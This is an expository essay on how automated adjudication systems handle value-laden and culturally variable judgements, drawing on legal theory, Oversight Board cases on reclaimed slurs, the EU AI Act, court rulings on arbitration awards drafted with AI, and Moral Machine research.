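# How automated adjudication systems can handle value-laden and culturally variable judgements

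## What value-laden judgements are and where machines make them

Automated adjudication is the use of software to decide individual cases under a set of norms, or to draft decisions that people then usually adopt. A norm is any requirement that the decider applies, written or unwritten, such as a statute, a company policy or an ethical principle. Some of this work is close to arithmetic, but much of it involves norms that contain words such as "fair", "harmful" and "proportionate", and people who agree on the facts of a case can still disagree about whether the word fits. The difficulty grows when one system serves many countries with different laws, languages and customs.

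Such words occur in every setting where software makes or drafts decisions. Courts rule on the best interests of a child. Public agencies judge whether a claimant is fit for work, or whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence. Online platforms decide whether posts are hateful, and company compliance departments decide whether a safeguard is adequate or a payment is suspicious enough to report. In arbitration, where the parties let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, the American Arbitration Association and its international division began to offer an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. The software evaluates the merits and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, according to AAA-ICDR (2025).

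Adjudication has a narrow and a broad sense. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal theorist Lon Fuller (1978) defined it narrowly, as a process that assures the affected party an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. A court or an arbitration board therefore adjudicates, but a judge at a livestock fair does not. The broad sense, which suits software better, is deciding a particular case by applying norms to its facts, with consequences for the parties. A platform that deletes a post before its author has heard of any complaint adjudicates only in this broad sense, at least until an appeal gives the author a chance to argue. Fuller inferred from his definition that people expect a ruling to be defensible on general grounds, unlike a trade of potatoes for onions, and this matters for machines too.

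### Fact, rule and value

A value-laden judgement ranks or weighs values, so nobody can reach it from facts and definitions alone. Suppose that the police stop a driver on a highway. How fast the car was going is a question of fact, which a radar gun can answer more or less accurately. If the law sets a limit of 65 miles per hour, whether 75 breaks it is a question of applying a clear rule, and the court needs to know only the speed. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) begins by contrasting this kind of rule with a law that requires drivers to go "no faster than is reasonable". To apply that law, the court must consider the rain, the traffic and perhaps the driver's reason for hurrying, and make a value-laden judgement about how much risk to other people a quicker journey justifies.

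The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) drew a similar distinction for politics in *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He wrote that when people agree about ends, the only remaining questions are about means, and these are technical.

The hard cases for an automated adjudicator are contested questions, on which informed and reasonable people still disagree after they have agreed on the facts. Disagreement alone does not make a question value-laden, since two witnesses may disagree about the colour of a traffic light when a camera could show which of them is wrong. Some value-laden judgements are also uncontroversial. Almost anyone would call driving at 90 miles per hour past a school gate in fog unreasonable.

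### Rules, standards and the edges of words

Lawyers call the 65 limit a rule and the reasonable-speed law a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that a rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterwards, from whoever decides the case. Setting a rule still involves a value judgement. Whoever chose 65 over 55 traded travel time against injuries, so the traffic court doesn't have to make that trade-off.

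Most real norms lie somewhere between pure rules and pure standards. Korobkin treats the two as ends of a spectrum and shows how a norm can move along it. If judges keep excusing drivers who speed to avoid a collision or to get a sick friend to hospital, the speed limit becomes more like a standard, because nobody can tell beforehand what the court will do. Precedent moves norms the other way. For example, a law might require landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court might rule that an apartment without heat fails that requirement. Once later courts treat the ruling as binding for every unheated apartment, the standard contains a rule. Balancing tests, which list the relevant factors but not their weights, are closer to standards.

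Some standards refer to a community's practice. If "reasonable" disposal of factory waste means whatever other firms in the trade do, an adjudicator can survey the trade, and much of the value question becomes a factual one, though someone still has to choose which community counts. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they work better when the same dispute recurs often, while standards suit disputes whose relevant facts vary widely. Platform cases are both frequent and varied, so neither form suits them well, and researchers have begun to test how well language models apply each.

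The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to doubt that careful drafting could turn every standard into a rule. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. A general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Logic cannot sort the penumbra, because the doubtful step is whether the case falls under the word at all, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding. Hart later used the term "open texture", borrowed from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, for the way an unforeseen case can put even a seemingly precise word in doubt.

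Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, thought that Hart had made even the core look too easy. A working military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial is a vehicle by any dictionary, but Fuller doubted that anyone could classify it without asking what the rule was for. His other example is a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One defendant is a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. The other had settled down with a blanket and pillow but was arrested before he fell asleep. Only the passenger slept, but Fuller invites the reader to fine the man with the blanket. A judge who interprets the statute narrowly by its text would convict the passenger, while one who interprets it broadly by its purpose would convict the other man. A keyword filter is an almost pure case of the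 textual strategy.

### Contested concepts and plural values

People at least agree on the central case of "vehicle". The British philosopher W. B. Gallie wrote about words whose central use is disputed. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he asks the reader to imagine a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no referees. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed, another on direction, a third on spin. "The champions" are whoever plays the game best, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that their own side does. They are all arguing about the same game, and no general principle could settle who is right.

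Gallie sets conditions for a concept of this kind:

- It accredits a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can rank those parts in different orders.
- Changing circumstances can modify the achievement in ways that nobody can predict.
- Each party knows that others contest its use, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

These conditions would also fit a confusion in which people use one word for two things, so Gallie adds two more conditions. The parties must all look back to a common exemplar, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. In one of his examples, democracy may mean primarily the power of a majority to remove a government, the equal chance of all citizens to reach office, or their continuous participation in political life. He thought social justice had just two rival descriptions: reward according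 to merit, and provision of a decent life for all who co-operate.

"Fair" and "just" fit this account well, but "hateful" and "harmful" fit it less well because they condemn, whereas Gallie was describing achievements. Applying his label to a hate-speech policy therefore stretches its meaning. His central claim still applies: a dispute can have respectable arguments on every side and none that can end it. If that is true of a word in a policy, a drafter who defines the word has taken a side, and the dispute will continue when cases arise.

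Berlin's value pluralism, the view that there are several real values which can conflict and cannot be reduced to one scale, offers an explanation of why some disputes do not end. Berlin wrote in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs", and strict justice can conflict with mercy within one person's conscience without either being a false value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he seems to have meant three things by calling values incommensurable: they have no common measure by which to compare them in the abstract, no value always takes priority, and no general procedure resolves their conflicts. Berlin still held that compromise is possible, that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering, and that the right decision depends mostly on the details of the concrete situation.

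It is easy to confuse this with moral relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines a version about truth, in which a moral judgement is true or false only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. "Polygamy is wrong" might then be true in one society and false in another. Berlin compared relativism to a difference over coffee, where one person likes it white, another likes it black, and there is nothing more to discuss. He thought values were different because people can understand one another's values across cultures and some values hold for everyone, whether or not people recognise them.

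Critics from Leo Strauss onwards have replied that pluralism and relativism are in effect the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Berlin partly agrees. Someone who takes white coffee can understand a taste for black, so the ability to understand other people's values is not enough to distinguish the two views. They differ more clearly on whom a value binds. A relativist can remove a conflict between values by assigning each to its own group ("liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals", in the political theorist Steven Lukes's parody). For a pluralist, both values may have a claim on the same person, and choosing one means a real loss of the other.

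Pluralism also differs from uncertainty. An uncertain judge thinks there is a right answer she hasn't found yet, so more evidence or thought should help. A pluralist judge may know everything relevant and still have to choose between conflicting values. A designer who sees the problem as uncertainty would probably build a system that gathers more information and reports its confidence. A designer who accepts relativism would probably have the system identify the right group and apply its outlook. If pluralism is correct, some cases will remain unresolved after both steps, and someone will have to choose and answer for what the choice gave up.

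### A slur between friends

Someone writes a post that affectionately calls a friend a slur, and both of them belong to the group the slur targets. The platform has one hate-speech policy for many countries. Does the post break it?

Five real disputes similar to this one reached the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) concerns five posts from 2025 that Meta had removed as hateful conduct and restored after the Board raised them.

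| Country | What the post contained | Why Meta restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | A drag queen on a podcast describes their own walk and dress with a Greek slur for gay men | The speaker used the word self-referentially |
| Germany | A user walking through Berlin applies the Turkish equivalent to themselves | The speaker used the word self-referentially |
| Ecuador | A commenter twice calls another user "my cholo" | Ecuadorians often use the word endearingly |
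| United States | In a rap battle, a white rapper answers a Black rapper's N-word lyrics by substituting "cracker" | The performers used the words self-referentially, with first-person language |
| India | A video about a 19th-century revolutionary, Udaiya Chamar, repeats the caste term "chamar" | The caption showed that the post concerned Dalit history |

The Ecuadorian comment is closest to the simplified case. "Cholo" has long demeaned indigenous and mestizo people of lower socioeconomic background, though some people have reclaimed it with pride. The user said the comment was a simple, affectionate greeting to a friend. What the comment said and who wrote it to whom are questions of fact, and whether the word is on Meta's list of designated slurs can be looked up, but the rest takes judgement. Meta defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation",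 and allows them when people use them self-referentially or in an empowering way and the intent is clear. A greeting to somebody else is not obviously self-reference, and "empowering" seems too strong a word for it, so on a narrow reading the comment stays down. Meta's own statement, *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), lists use in a positive context as a further ground for allowing a slur, which is closer to Fuller's way of reading than to a literal one.

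The decision has limited weight as evidence. It is a summary decision, which the Board reserves for errors Meta has already conceded. A panel approves it without public comments, and it sets no precedent. Five conceded errors do not establish an error rate, and the Board did not report whether software or human reviewers made the original removals. The Board did see a continuing pattern of overenforcement, and noted that only one of the five posts was in English. In 2024 it asked Meta to publish audits of its human and automated enforcement that outsiders could compare across languages. Meta has since launched a first version of a new measurement system, but has not yet shared the data.

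### Three sources of variation

Answers to the slur case can differ between countries because their laws differ. Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the United States protects it, so two courts can reach opposite results on the same sentence even if they agree about what it means and how vile it is. Lawyers can look up these differences, but deciding which country's law governs a cross-border post is harder.

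Differences in social meaning need another kind of expertise. "My cholo" may be a greeting in one town and an insult in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism, the philosopher J. David Velleman holds that communities construct the available types of action differently, so they may not be judging the same act. He concludes that moralities are valid only locally. One can accept his observation without this conclusion, because two towns may agree that nobody should degrade a neighbour and differ only over which words do so.

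A platform can misjudge meaning by treating a word as a slur when it isn't one or by missing abuse. In *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the Oversight Board found that Meta should not have counted the word "tugeges" as a slur when the comment appeared. In *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), Meta had left up posts that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys, and the Board asked for regionally appropriate, up-to-date training data for automated enforcement. People who know the local language can correct many such errors, though speakers in the same place may also disagree about a word.

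The remaining source of variation is how people rank values. Two moderators in Quito may know the same law and hear "my cholo" in the same friendly way, yet still disagree. One thinks silencing people for using a word they have reclaimed is the greater harm. The other worries more about strangers who read the thread and remember the word as an insult, and about bigots who will exploit the exception. Researchers can measure how often people disagree about reclaimed slurs, but a better translation would not settle this disagreement, and neither would a separate policy for each country, since both moderators live in the same city.

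## Deciding which questions a machine may decide

The two moderators in Quito disagree about only one part of their case. They agree about whether the word is on the platform's list, who wrote the comment to whom, and how local readers would understand it. Software could plausibly answer all three of those questions. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a machine may decide each question in the case than whether it may decide the case as a whole.

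Michael Lee, a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, took a similar view in September 2026, when he told the parties to a class action to look into using AI on a huge body of evidence. He wrote that the aim was to give technology the work "which does not itself require human judgment" and save professional and judicial judgement for the rest. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, the South African lawyer Milo (2026) quotes the order with approval. The order does not say how to tell which work requires human judgement.

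### A sorting procedure

No standard procedure exists, but the distinctions between fact, rule and value suggest one:

1. List the questions that the decision has to answer, finely enough that each has its own answer.
2. Mark the value-laden questions.
3. Check whether someone with authority has already settled the marked questions, in a statute, a binding precedent or a published policy. Applying a settled answer is close to applying a rule.
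4. For the questions that remain open, weigh the stakes, the reversibility of a mistake, the parties' consent and the volume of cases.
5. Give each question to software, to a person, or to software that prepares the ground for a person.

The second step is easy to get wrong because a hard factual question can look like a value-laden one. Suppose a warehouse worker with chronic back pain claims a disability benefit. How long she can stand before the pain stops her is a question of fact, even though it is difficult to establish and two doctors may disagree about it. But how much pain a person should have to work through before the state counts her as unfit is a question of value, which even a perfect measurement of her pain would not answer.

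| Case | Question | Kind | Who could decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Are her earnings below the limit? | Clear rule | Software |
| Benefit | How long can she stand? | Fact, often uncertain | Software gathers the records, and a doctor examines her if they conflict |
| Benefit | How much pain makes someone unfit for work? | Value-laden, perhaps partly settled by regulations or precedent | Software where the answer is settled, an official where it is not |
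| Post | Is the word on the list of slurs? | Fact | Software |
| Post | Would local readers take it as a greeting? | Fact about social meaning | Software tested on local usage, or a local speaker |
| Post | Should friends be free to use it where strangers can read it? | Value-laden and contested | People settle it as policy, and software applies the policy |

The factors in the fourth step explain why the two value-laden questions in the table are treated differently. The worker could lose her income, the commenter only a posted greeting. A platform can restore a post in seconds, although the conversation may have moved on. An agency can repay missed benefits, but it cannot undo an eviction that the missing money caused.

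These cases also differ in how far people have consented. Two companies in a commercial arbitration can choose how to settle their dispute, and Milo argues that they may give AI a more substantive role if they know what they are agreeing to. The worker has no such choice, because there is only one welfare agency. A platform's user has consented only weakly, by clicking to accept its terms of service.

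A large caseload is a reason both for and against automation. When millions of cases arrive, people cannot give each one careful thought, and the delay does harm of its own. But software repeats any value choice it contains in every case, so a harsh setting in a national system affects all claimants, not just those assigned to one harsh official.

There is no formula for combining these factors. One defensible rule is to have a person decide any open value question when the stakes are high and a mistake is hard to reverse, and to consider consent and volume only in other cases. Some people may reject even this rule, because delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a court backlog ruins a business. Who decides can also depend on the outcome. An agency might let software grant clear claims and leave every refusal to an official, because a mistaken grant does the claimant little harm, though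 it costs the public money.

### Three types of administrative decision

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". To work out where such uses belong, Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, divides what agencies do into three types:

- **High-volume, low-discretion adjudication.** Officials match facts to fairly determinate criteria, as in benefits claims, licences and permits.
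- **Technical rulemaking with complex records.** Agencies combine scientific evidence, economic analysis and policy judgement into general requirements, such as air quality standards.
- **High-salience, value-laden trade-offs.** Reasonable people disagree even where the science is settled. Examples are drug safety against patients' access to drugs, and privacy against security in surveillance.

Caputo is most hopeful about AI in high-volume work, where it could process applications, flag unusual cases and explain to claimants why the agency turned them down. In technical rulemaking, it could make expert judgement easier to audit without replacing it. He thinks the risks are most serious in value-laden trade-offs, because these need a democratic mandate that no technical system can supply. Presenting software as able to resolve them risks "values laundering", his term for hiding a normative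 choice behind an appearance of neutrality. The software should instead show people which choice they face and who would gain or lose from each option.

The classification works well for whole programmes of government activity but less well for individual cases. Caputo puts benefits claims in the high-volume type, and most of the warehouse worker's claim belongs there. But the routine form also includes the question about pain, which involves a small version of the trade-offs in his third type, between the needs of people who cannot work and the money and effort of those who can. An agency that labels the whole claim "low-discretion" may automate that question without noticing.

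The label also affects how an auditor would check the system. Caputo proposes estimating the error and bias rates of mass adjudication by sampling cases and appeals. This is straightforward for the earnings limit, but an auditor can't count errors on the pain question until someone has decided how much pain is too much.

The slur between friends fits Caputo's scheme even less neatly, partly because he is writing about American agencies and a platform is a private company. Like benefits claims, such posts come in enormous numbers, but the norm leaves room for the kind of disagreement that he reserves for great public questions. The policy on reclaimed slurs has high salience even though no single post does, since it governs how whole communities may talk about themselves. It therefore seems better to apply his types to the questions within a decision, and to judge the salience of a value choice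 across all the cases it will govern.

### The case against automating value judgements, and the reply

Some people would stop the procedure at its second step and keep every value-laden question away from machines. South Africa's deputy justice minister, Andries Nel, told a conference in July 2026 that AI "can't understand the moral weight of a decision", according to SAnews' *Justice in the digital age must serve humanity, not replace it* (2026). This claim is about AI's abilities, so better models could in principle weaken it.

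Nyrup, Whittlestone and Cave's argument in *Why Value Judgements Should Not Be Automated* depends less on what machines can do. They submitted the paper to the UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life, which was reviewing how AI affects standards across the public sector. Of the seven principles that British public servants are expected to follow, the paper identifies four that AI is especially likely to affect: objectivity, openness, accountability and leadership. Algorithmic bias can threaten objectivity. Opacity, which takes several forms in AI systems, makes it harder to be open. Public servants then find it harder to be accountable and to lead properly.

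Suppose the warehouse worker asks the official why her pain did not count for more. On this argument, if software did the weighing and the official cannot see how, he has no reason to give her, and his superiors cannot tell whether to correct him. This could be true even if the software gave her pain a sensible weight. Human officials are not always open about their reasons either, and reliable explanations from the software would remove part of the worry. But there would still need to be someone who can answer for the choice.

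The usual objection to leaving facts to machines and values to people is that the division does not hold, because values enter the factual part too. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* treats it as widely accepted that no machine-learning (ML) system is neutral, since developers choose the training data, the model's architecture and the objective that it optimises. Standard training objectives aim at accuracy, which can conflict with fairness or privacy. On the paper's account, a developer who ignores the conflict has still resolved it in favour of accuracy.

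The philosopher Justin Biddle made this case in 2022 for software that predicts recidivism, meaning whether a defendant will offend again. He argued that building such a system requires trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decisions do. A simplified calculation shows where one of them sits. Suppose that the software estimates a probability *p* that a defendant will reoffend if released. Let *R* be the harm of releasing someone who does reoffend, and *D* the harm of detaining someone who would not have. Detention does less expected harm when

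*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *R*).

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongful detention is twice as bad as wrongful release, the threshold rises to about 0.67, and if wrongful release is four times as bad, it falls to 0.2. A defendant with a score of 0.4 is released under the first two thresholds and detained under the third, although the prediction is the same in all three cases. No amount of crime data can show how the two harms compare. A court that says it uses the software "only for the facts" but detains everyone whom the vendor labels "high risk" has adopted the vendor's judgement of how they compare.

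Categories can hide a value judgement in the same way. If people labelling training posts can choose only "hateful" or "acceptable", they have to put a reclaimed slur under one of them. Whoever chose those labels has therefore partly decided how to treat reclaimed slurs before any model exists.

The reply refutes the idea that an institution can keep values out of its software by asking it only for predictions. It does not show that software should make value judgements, and it strengthens Nyrup and colleagues' concern about openness, because nobody can answer for a threshold they do not know about. Removing the software would not remove the threshold, because a judge who decides bail unaided also trades one error against the other, usually without stating the rate. Both sides could accept a system in which accountable people choose and publish *D* and *R*, and the software applies the result.

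They would still disagree about cases where nobody can set the weights beforehand. If Berlin was right that such choices depend mostly on the concrete situation, an agency that published a number for the pain question would treat some claimants badly, however carefully it chose the number, and it would have to decide whether consistency and speed justify that.

### What the law allows

Legal limits on automated adjudication depend mainly on who decides and in what kind of proceeding, and only loosely on whether the question is one of fact or value.

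The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assist judicial authorities or serve in alternative dispute resolution (Annex III, point 8(a)). The AAA-ICDR arbitrator would probably fall within this class if offered in the EU. One example from the European Commission is software that analyses the facts and submissions, identifies the applicable law and then drafts all or part of a judgment. The Act allows high-risk systems but imposes duties, including human oversight under Article 14. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation separately restricts wholly automated decisions.

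The law firm PLMJ's list of the eight areas in Annex III also includes essential public benefits, so the warehouse worker's claim could come under the Act. Content moderation is not on the list, which suggests that software deciding the slur case would fall outside the high-risk class.

As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS and the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 6(3) also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes that assessment itself. Under the adopted regulation, it must still document the assessment before selling the system and register the system in a public database, and national authorities should be able to ask for the document.

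The boundaries of the high-risk class are still somewhat unsettled. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May. Cuatrecasas reports that the draft excludes tools lawyers use for their own work, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority.

#### The Quebec award

Courts have reviewed decisions by people who apparently used AI without telling anyone. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

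A company that housed adults for a public health body claimed an estimated 1,225,000 dollars for places it had kept ready but that stood empty. Its contract allowed 90 days to give notice of a disagreement, but the company gave notice almost three years after the health body's final refusal, so the arbitrator dismissed the claim as late. Quebec courts may not review the merits of an award, so Sheehan asked instead whether the arbitrator had followed the agreed procedure, in which the parties chose one person from a list of ten to decide.

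The award relied on one scholarly article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitration, none of which could be found, according to the translated excerpts in Barry Sookman (2026). Sheehan concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and had failed to review the result. Invented citations are strong evidence that nobody checked the text, but the inference of delegation is open to some doubt, because an arbitrator might reach his own conclusion and then let software write it up. Sheehan added that not every award with a false reference should be invalidated, since the use of AI might be minimal or concern a minor point.

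The judgment addresses values in one item on a list of risks, which states that algorithms generally cannot take account of human values whose application varies with the circumstances, because programs follow fixed logic to a predetermined result. This description fits a tax calculator better than a language model, and the next item on the list describes AI as statistical. The annulment did not depend on this passage. The case was about a deadline, and Sheehan objected to delegation itself.

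#### FJL v TGO

*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, involved a value-laden standard, the best interests of two children. Their father wanted to move them from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge refused and ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father appealed. The judgment behind that order contained 11 agreed discrepancies, including wrong citations, passages attributed to the wrong case and a decision that does not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA".

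On 31 July 2026 three judges unanimously left the order in place. Two of them declined to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman, who wrote separately, thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case, but she did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself. She reconsidered the application using real authorities and reached the same result. Milo reports that she sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which can investigate the acting judge's conduct.

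Her remarks on machine decisions are therefore one judge's view of a hypothetical. If she had been able to conclude that the "true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of section 34 of the Constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal. After looking at Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, she distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker. An AI assistant may summarise, research, edit and help with drafting, if the judge verifies the output. She found no reported case in those countries that accepted AI as a decision-maker.

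#### India and China

India's Supreme Court was stricter about false authorities than Sheehan was. On 2 July 2026, in a judgment that Opperman quotes, it held that a decision is no decision in law if even "an iota" of hallucinated material enters the process, whether or not the material affected the result. The court did not restrict legitimate uses of AI.

A committee of the same court had published draft regulations for consultation on 3 June. The draft, as quoted by the blogger rawveg in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (2026), keeps AI "strictly subservient to human judgment". It would allow AI to be used for scheduling, transcription, translation and legal research. It would forbid AI to adjudicate, sentence or score risks, including the risk of reoffending, eligibility for bail and the credibility of witnesses, and no authority could relax these bans. The ban on risk scores would keep a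 vendor's risk threshold out of the courtroom, but each judge's own threshold would remain unstated. India had more than 56 million cases pending at the time, so the committee evidently did not think that caseload could justify machine judgment.

China's Supreme People's Court set a similar limit in opinions it issued in December 2022. AI may not decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Its output can serve only as a reference, and the judge remains responsible for the decision.

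#### Drafting and deciding

All these limits depend on the distinction between helping a judge and deciding for one, and drafting is a borderline case. Courts have long let human assistants draft. Milo once wrote the first draft of an arbitration award as the arbitrator's junior, and the losing party complained that the arbitrator had delegated his job. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award. The parties had agreed to an assistant, and the test was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

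But Milo drafted from views that the arbitrator had already formed, whereas a language model asked for a draft award can supply the views as well as the prose. The Quebec Superior Court, drawing on an earlier appeal judgment, explained that this matters because people who decide cases often discover that their first impression was wrong when they try to write down the reasons for it. An arbitrator who receives finished reasons for a conclusion he hasn't yet reached can still read them critically, but he no longer has to try to write them himself.

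## Choosing whose norms apply

Any policy that settles an open value question favours somebody's view. The norm for judging the comment "my cholo" could come from the American company that runs the site, from Ecuadorian law, from the indigenous and mestizo people whom the word has long demeaned, or from a human rights treaty that most states have joined. How much the choice matters depends on how much people in different places disagree.

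### How far moral judgements vary

The best-known attempt to measure this is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016 that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed two groups, one of which had to die. The groups differed in up to nine ways, such as their number, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally.

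Because the site varied these factors at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. They took the probability that visitors spared characters with an attribute and subtracted the probability that they spared characters with its opposite. For youth against age, the difference was 0.49. Since one group always survives, visitors choosing between a young group and an old one spared the young about three times in four. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

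Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their nine scores. This produced three clusters: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (mainly Latin America, with France and places it had influenced). The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Many of the differences were in the strength of a preference rather than its direction. For example, people in nearly all countries preferred to spare women, but this preference was far stronger in some countries than in others.

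*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) draws on the project's published country scores for sparing more people, which are 0.00 for Japan, 0.21 for China, 0.53 for Mexico and 0.68 for the United States. The scale runs from the weakest national preference among 117 countries to the strongest, so Japan's zero means only that its preference was the weakest. A designer who used that zero as a weight would build a machine for Japan that ignored the number of deaths, which the score does not support.

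Critics also doubted what the website had measured. Visitors had to choose who would die, and Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this forced choice had produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. When they let people ask for equal treatment, many did. Wording also affected these answers. In a second study with a less favourable framing, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The website's sample was also self-selected, as Awad and colleagues acknowledged, and probably resembled the internet users most interested in driverless cars.

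Even a perfect survey would not show whether anyone should act on it. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) points out that the recorded preferences include sacrificing people who are old, overweight or homeless. A German government commission had ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues warned that governments refusing to favour children should expect a backlash, but they did not ask governments to follow public opinion.

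Research on other sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several, found a similar mix of agreement and variation. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, people in 42 countries ranked three such dilemmas in the same order of acceptability, but people in Eastern countries were less willing to accept the sacrifice. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports that the killer's use of personal force, such as pushing the victim, affected people's judgements in every cultural region. It also found no strong link between a culture's individualism and its members' judgements, which makes it harder to predict a person's answer from a national stereotype.

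Moderators rarely have to judge dilemmas about runaway vehicles, so a study of everyday manners is more relevant to their work. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviours, such as cursing, kissing and arguing, in ten situations, such as a funeral, a library and a job interview. They also said why somebody might disapprove: the behaviour was vulgar, it was inconsiderate, or it made no sense.

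Some societies put more weight on care and liberty, and others on loyalty, authority and purity. Those that stressed care and liberty were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour that would bother other people in a particular situation. In the 26 societies where the researchers could compare norms over twenty years, norms had become more permissive overall but stricter towards the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours. At least 55% of the participants were students, and the average age was 27, so older people may well follow different norms.

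The survey did not cover slurs, but its pattern suggests a problem with giving each country a single "tolerance" setting. A society that stresses liberty should tolerate "my cholo" more than others do if readers find it merely coarse, but might tolerate it less if they find it hurtful. A setting that is right for swearing could therefore be wrong for slurs, and either setting could be out of date within a generation.

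### One global norm

The simplest response to this variation is to apply the same norm everywhere. A user who moves from Quito to Berlin then faces the same rule, and no local majority can obtain a harsher rule for a minority it dislikes. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on workshops in which 33 people who work on content moderation agreed that good moderation is consistent.

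The participants were much less happy with how companies write global rules. One said that people in the United States write most policies, which then apply to users elsewhere who may not be able to read them in their own language. Another pointed out that "intimate image" means different things in Saudi Arabia and Finland, but that moderators cannot have a policy for each culture. Companies that try to satisfy everybody tend to write rules too vague to apply. "There is no global set of values," one participant said, and a company eventually has to choose its own. The 33 participants are insiders who know how companies write global rules, but their accounts cannot show how often those rules fail.

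Whether a global norm removes the slur between friends depends on how the norm is written. A rule that removes every listed slur unless the speaker is describing themselves would remove "my cholo", because the writer was addressing someone else. A standard that removes slurs used to demean people would leave it up. The word's meaning varies from town to town, so decisions under the same standard would vary too.

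### The law of the place

Courts have an old method for disputes that touch several countries, known as choice of law. It starts after a court has decided that it may hear the case, and it usually runs as follows:

1. **Classify the issue.** The court asks whether the dispute concerns a contract, an injury, a marriage or something else.
2. **Find the connecting factor.** Each class has a fact that ties it to a country. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the usual factor for an injury outside a contract is the place where the damage occurs. For contracts, the Rome I Regulation generally lets the parties choose.
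3. **Check for exceptions.** If both parties to an injury claim live in the same country, Rome II normally applies that country's law. A court can also depart from the usual factor when the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country.
4. **Apply the law of that country**, even if it is foreign to the court.
5. **Check the result against public policy.** The court refuses to apply a foreign rule if the outcome would be manifestly incompatible with the basic principles of its own legal order.

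Software could do much of this, since a person's residence is a matter of fact. But somebody has to choose the connecting factor, and that choice favours some people over others. In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), a businessman in the Australian state of Victoria sued an American publisher for defamation over an article it had uploaded to servers in New Jersey. The publisher wanted the law of the place of upload to apply. The High Court of Australia held that the defamation happened where readers downloaded the article, so the law of Victoria applied. A download rule protects the people publishers write about but exposes publishers to the laws of many countries, while an upload rule would let publishers settle wherever the law suits them. EU lawmakers could not agree on a connecting factor for defamation, so they left defamation out of Rome II.

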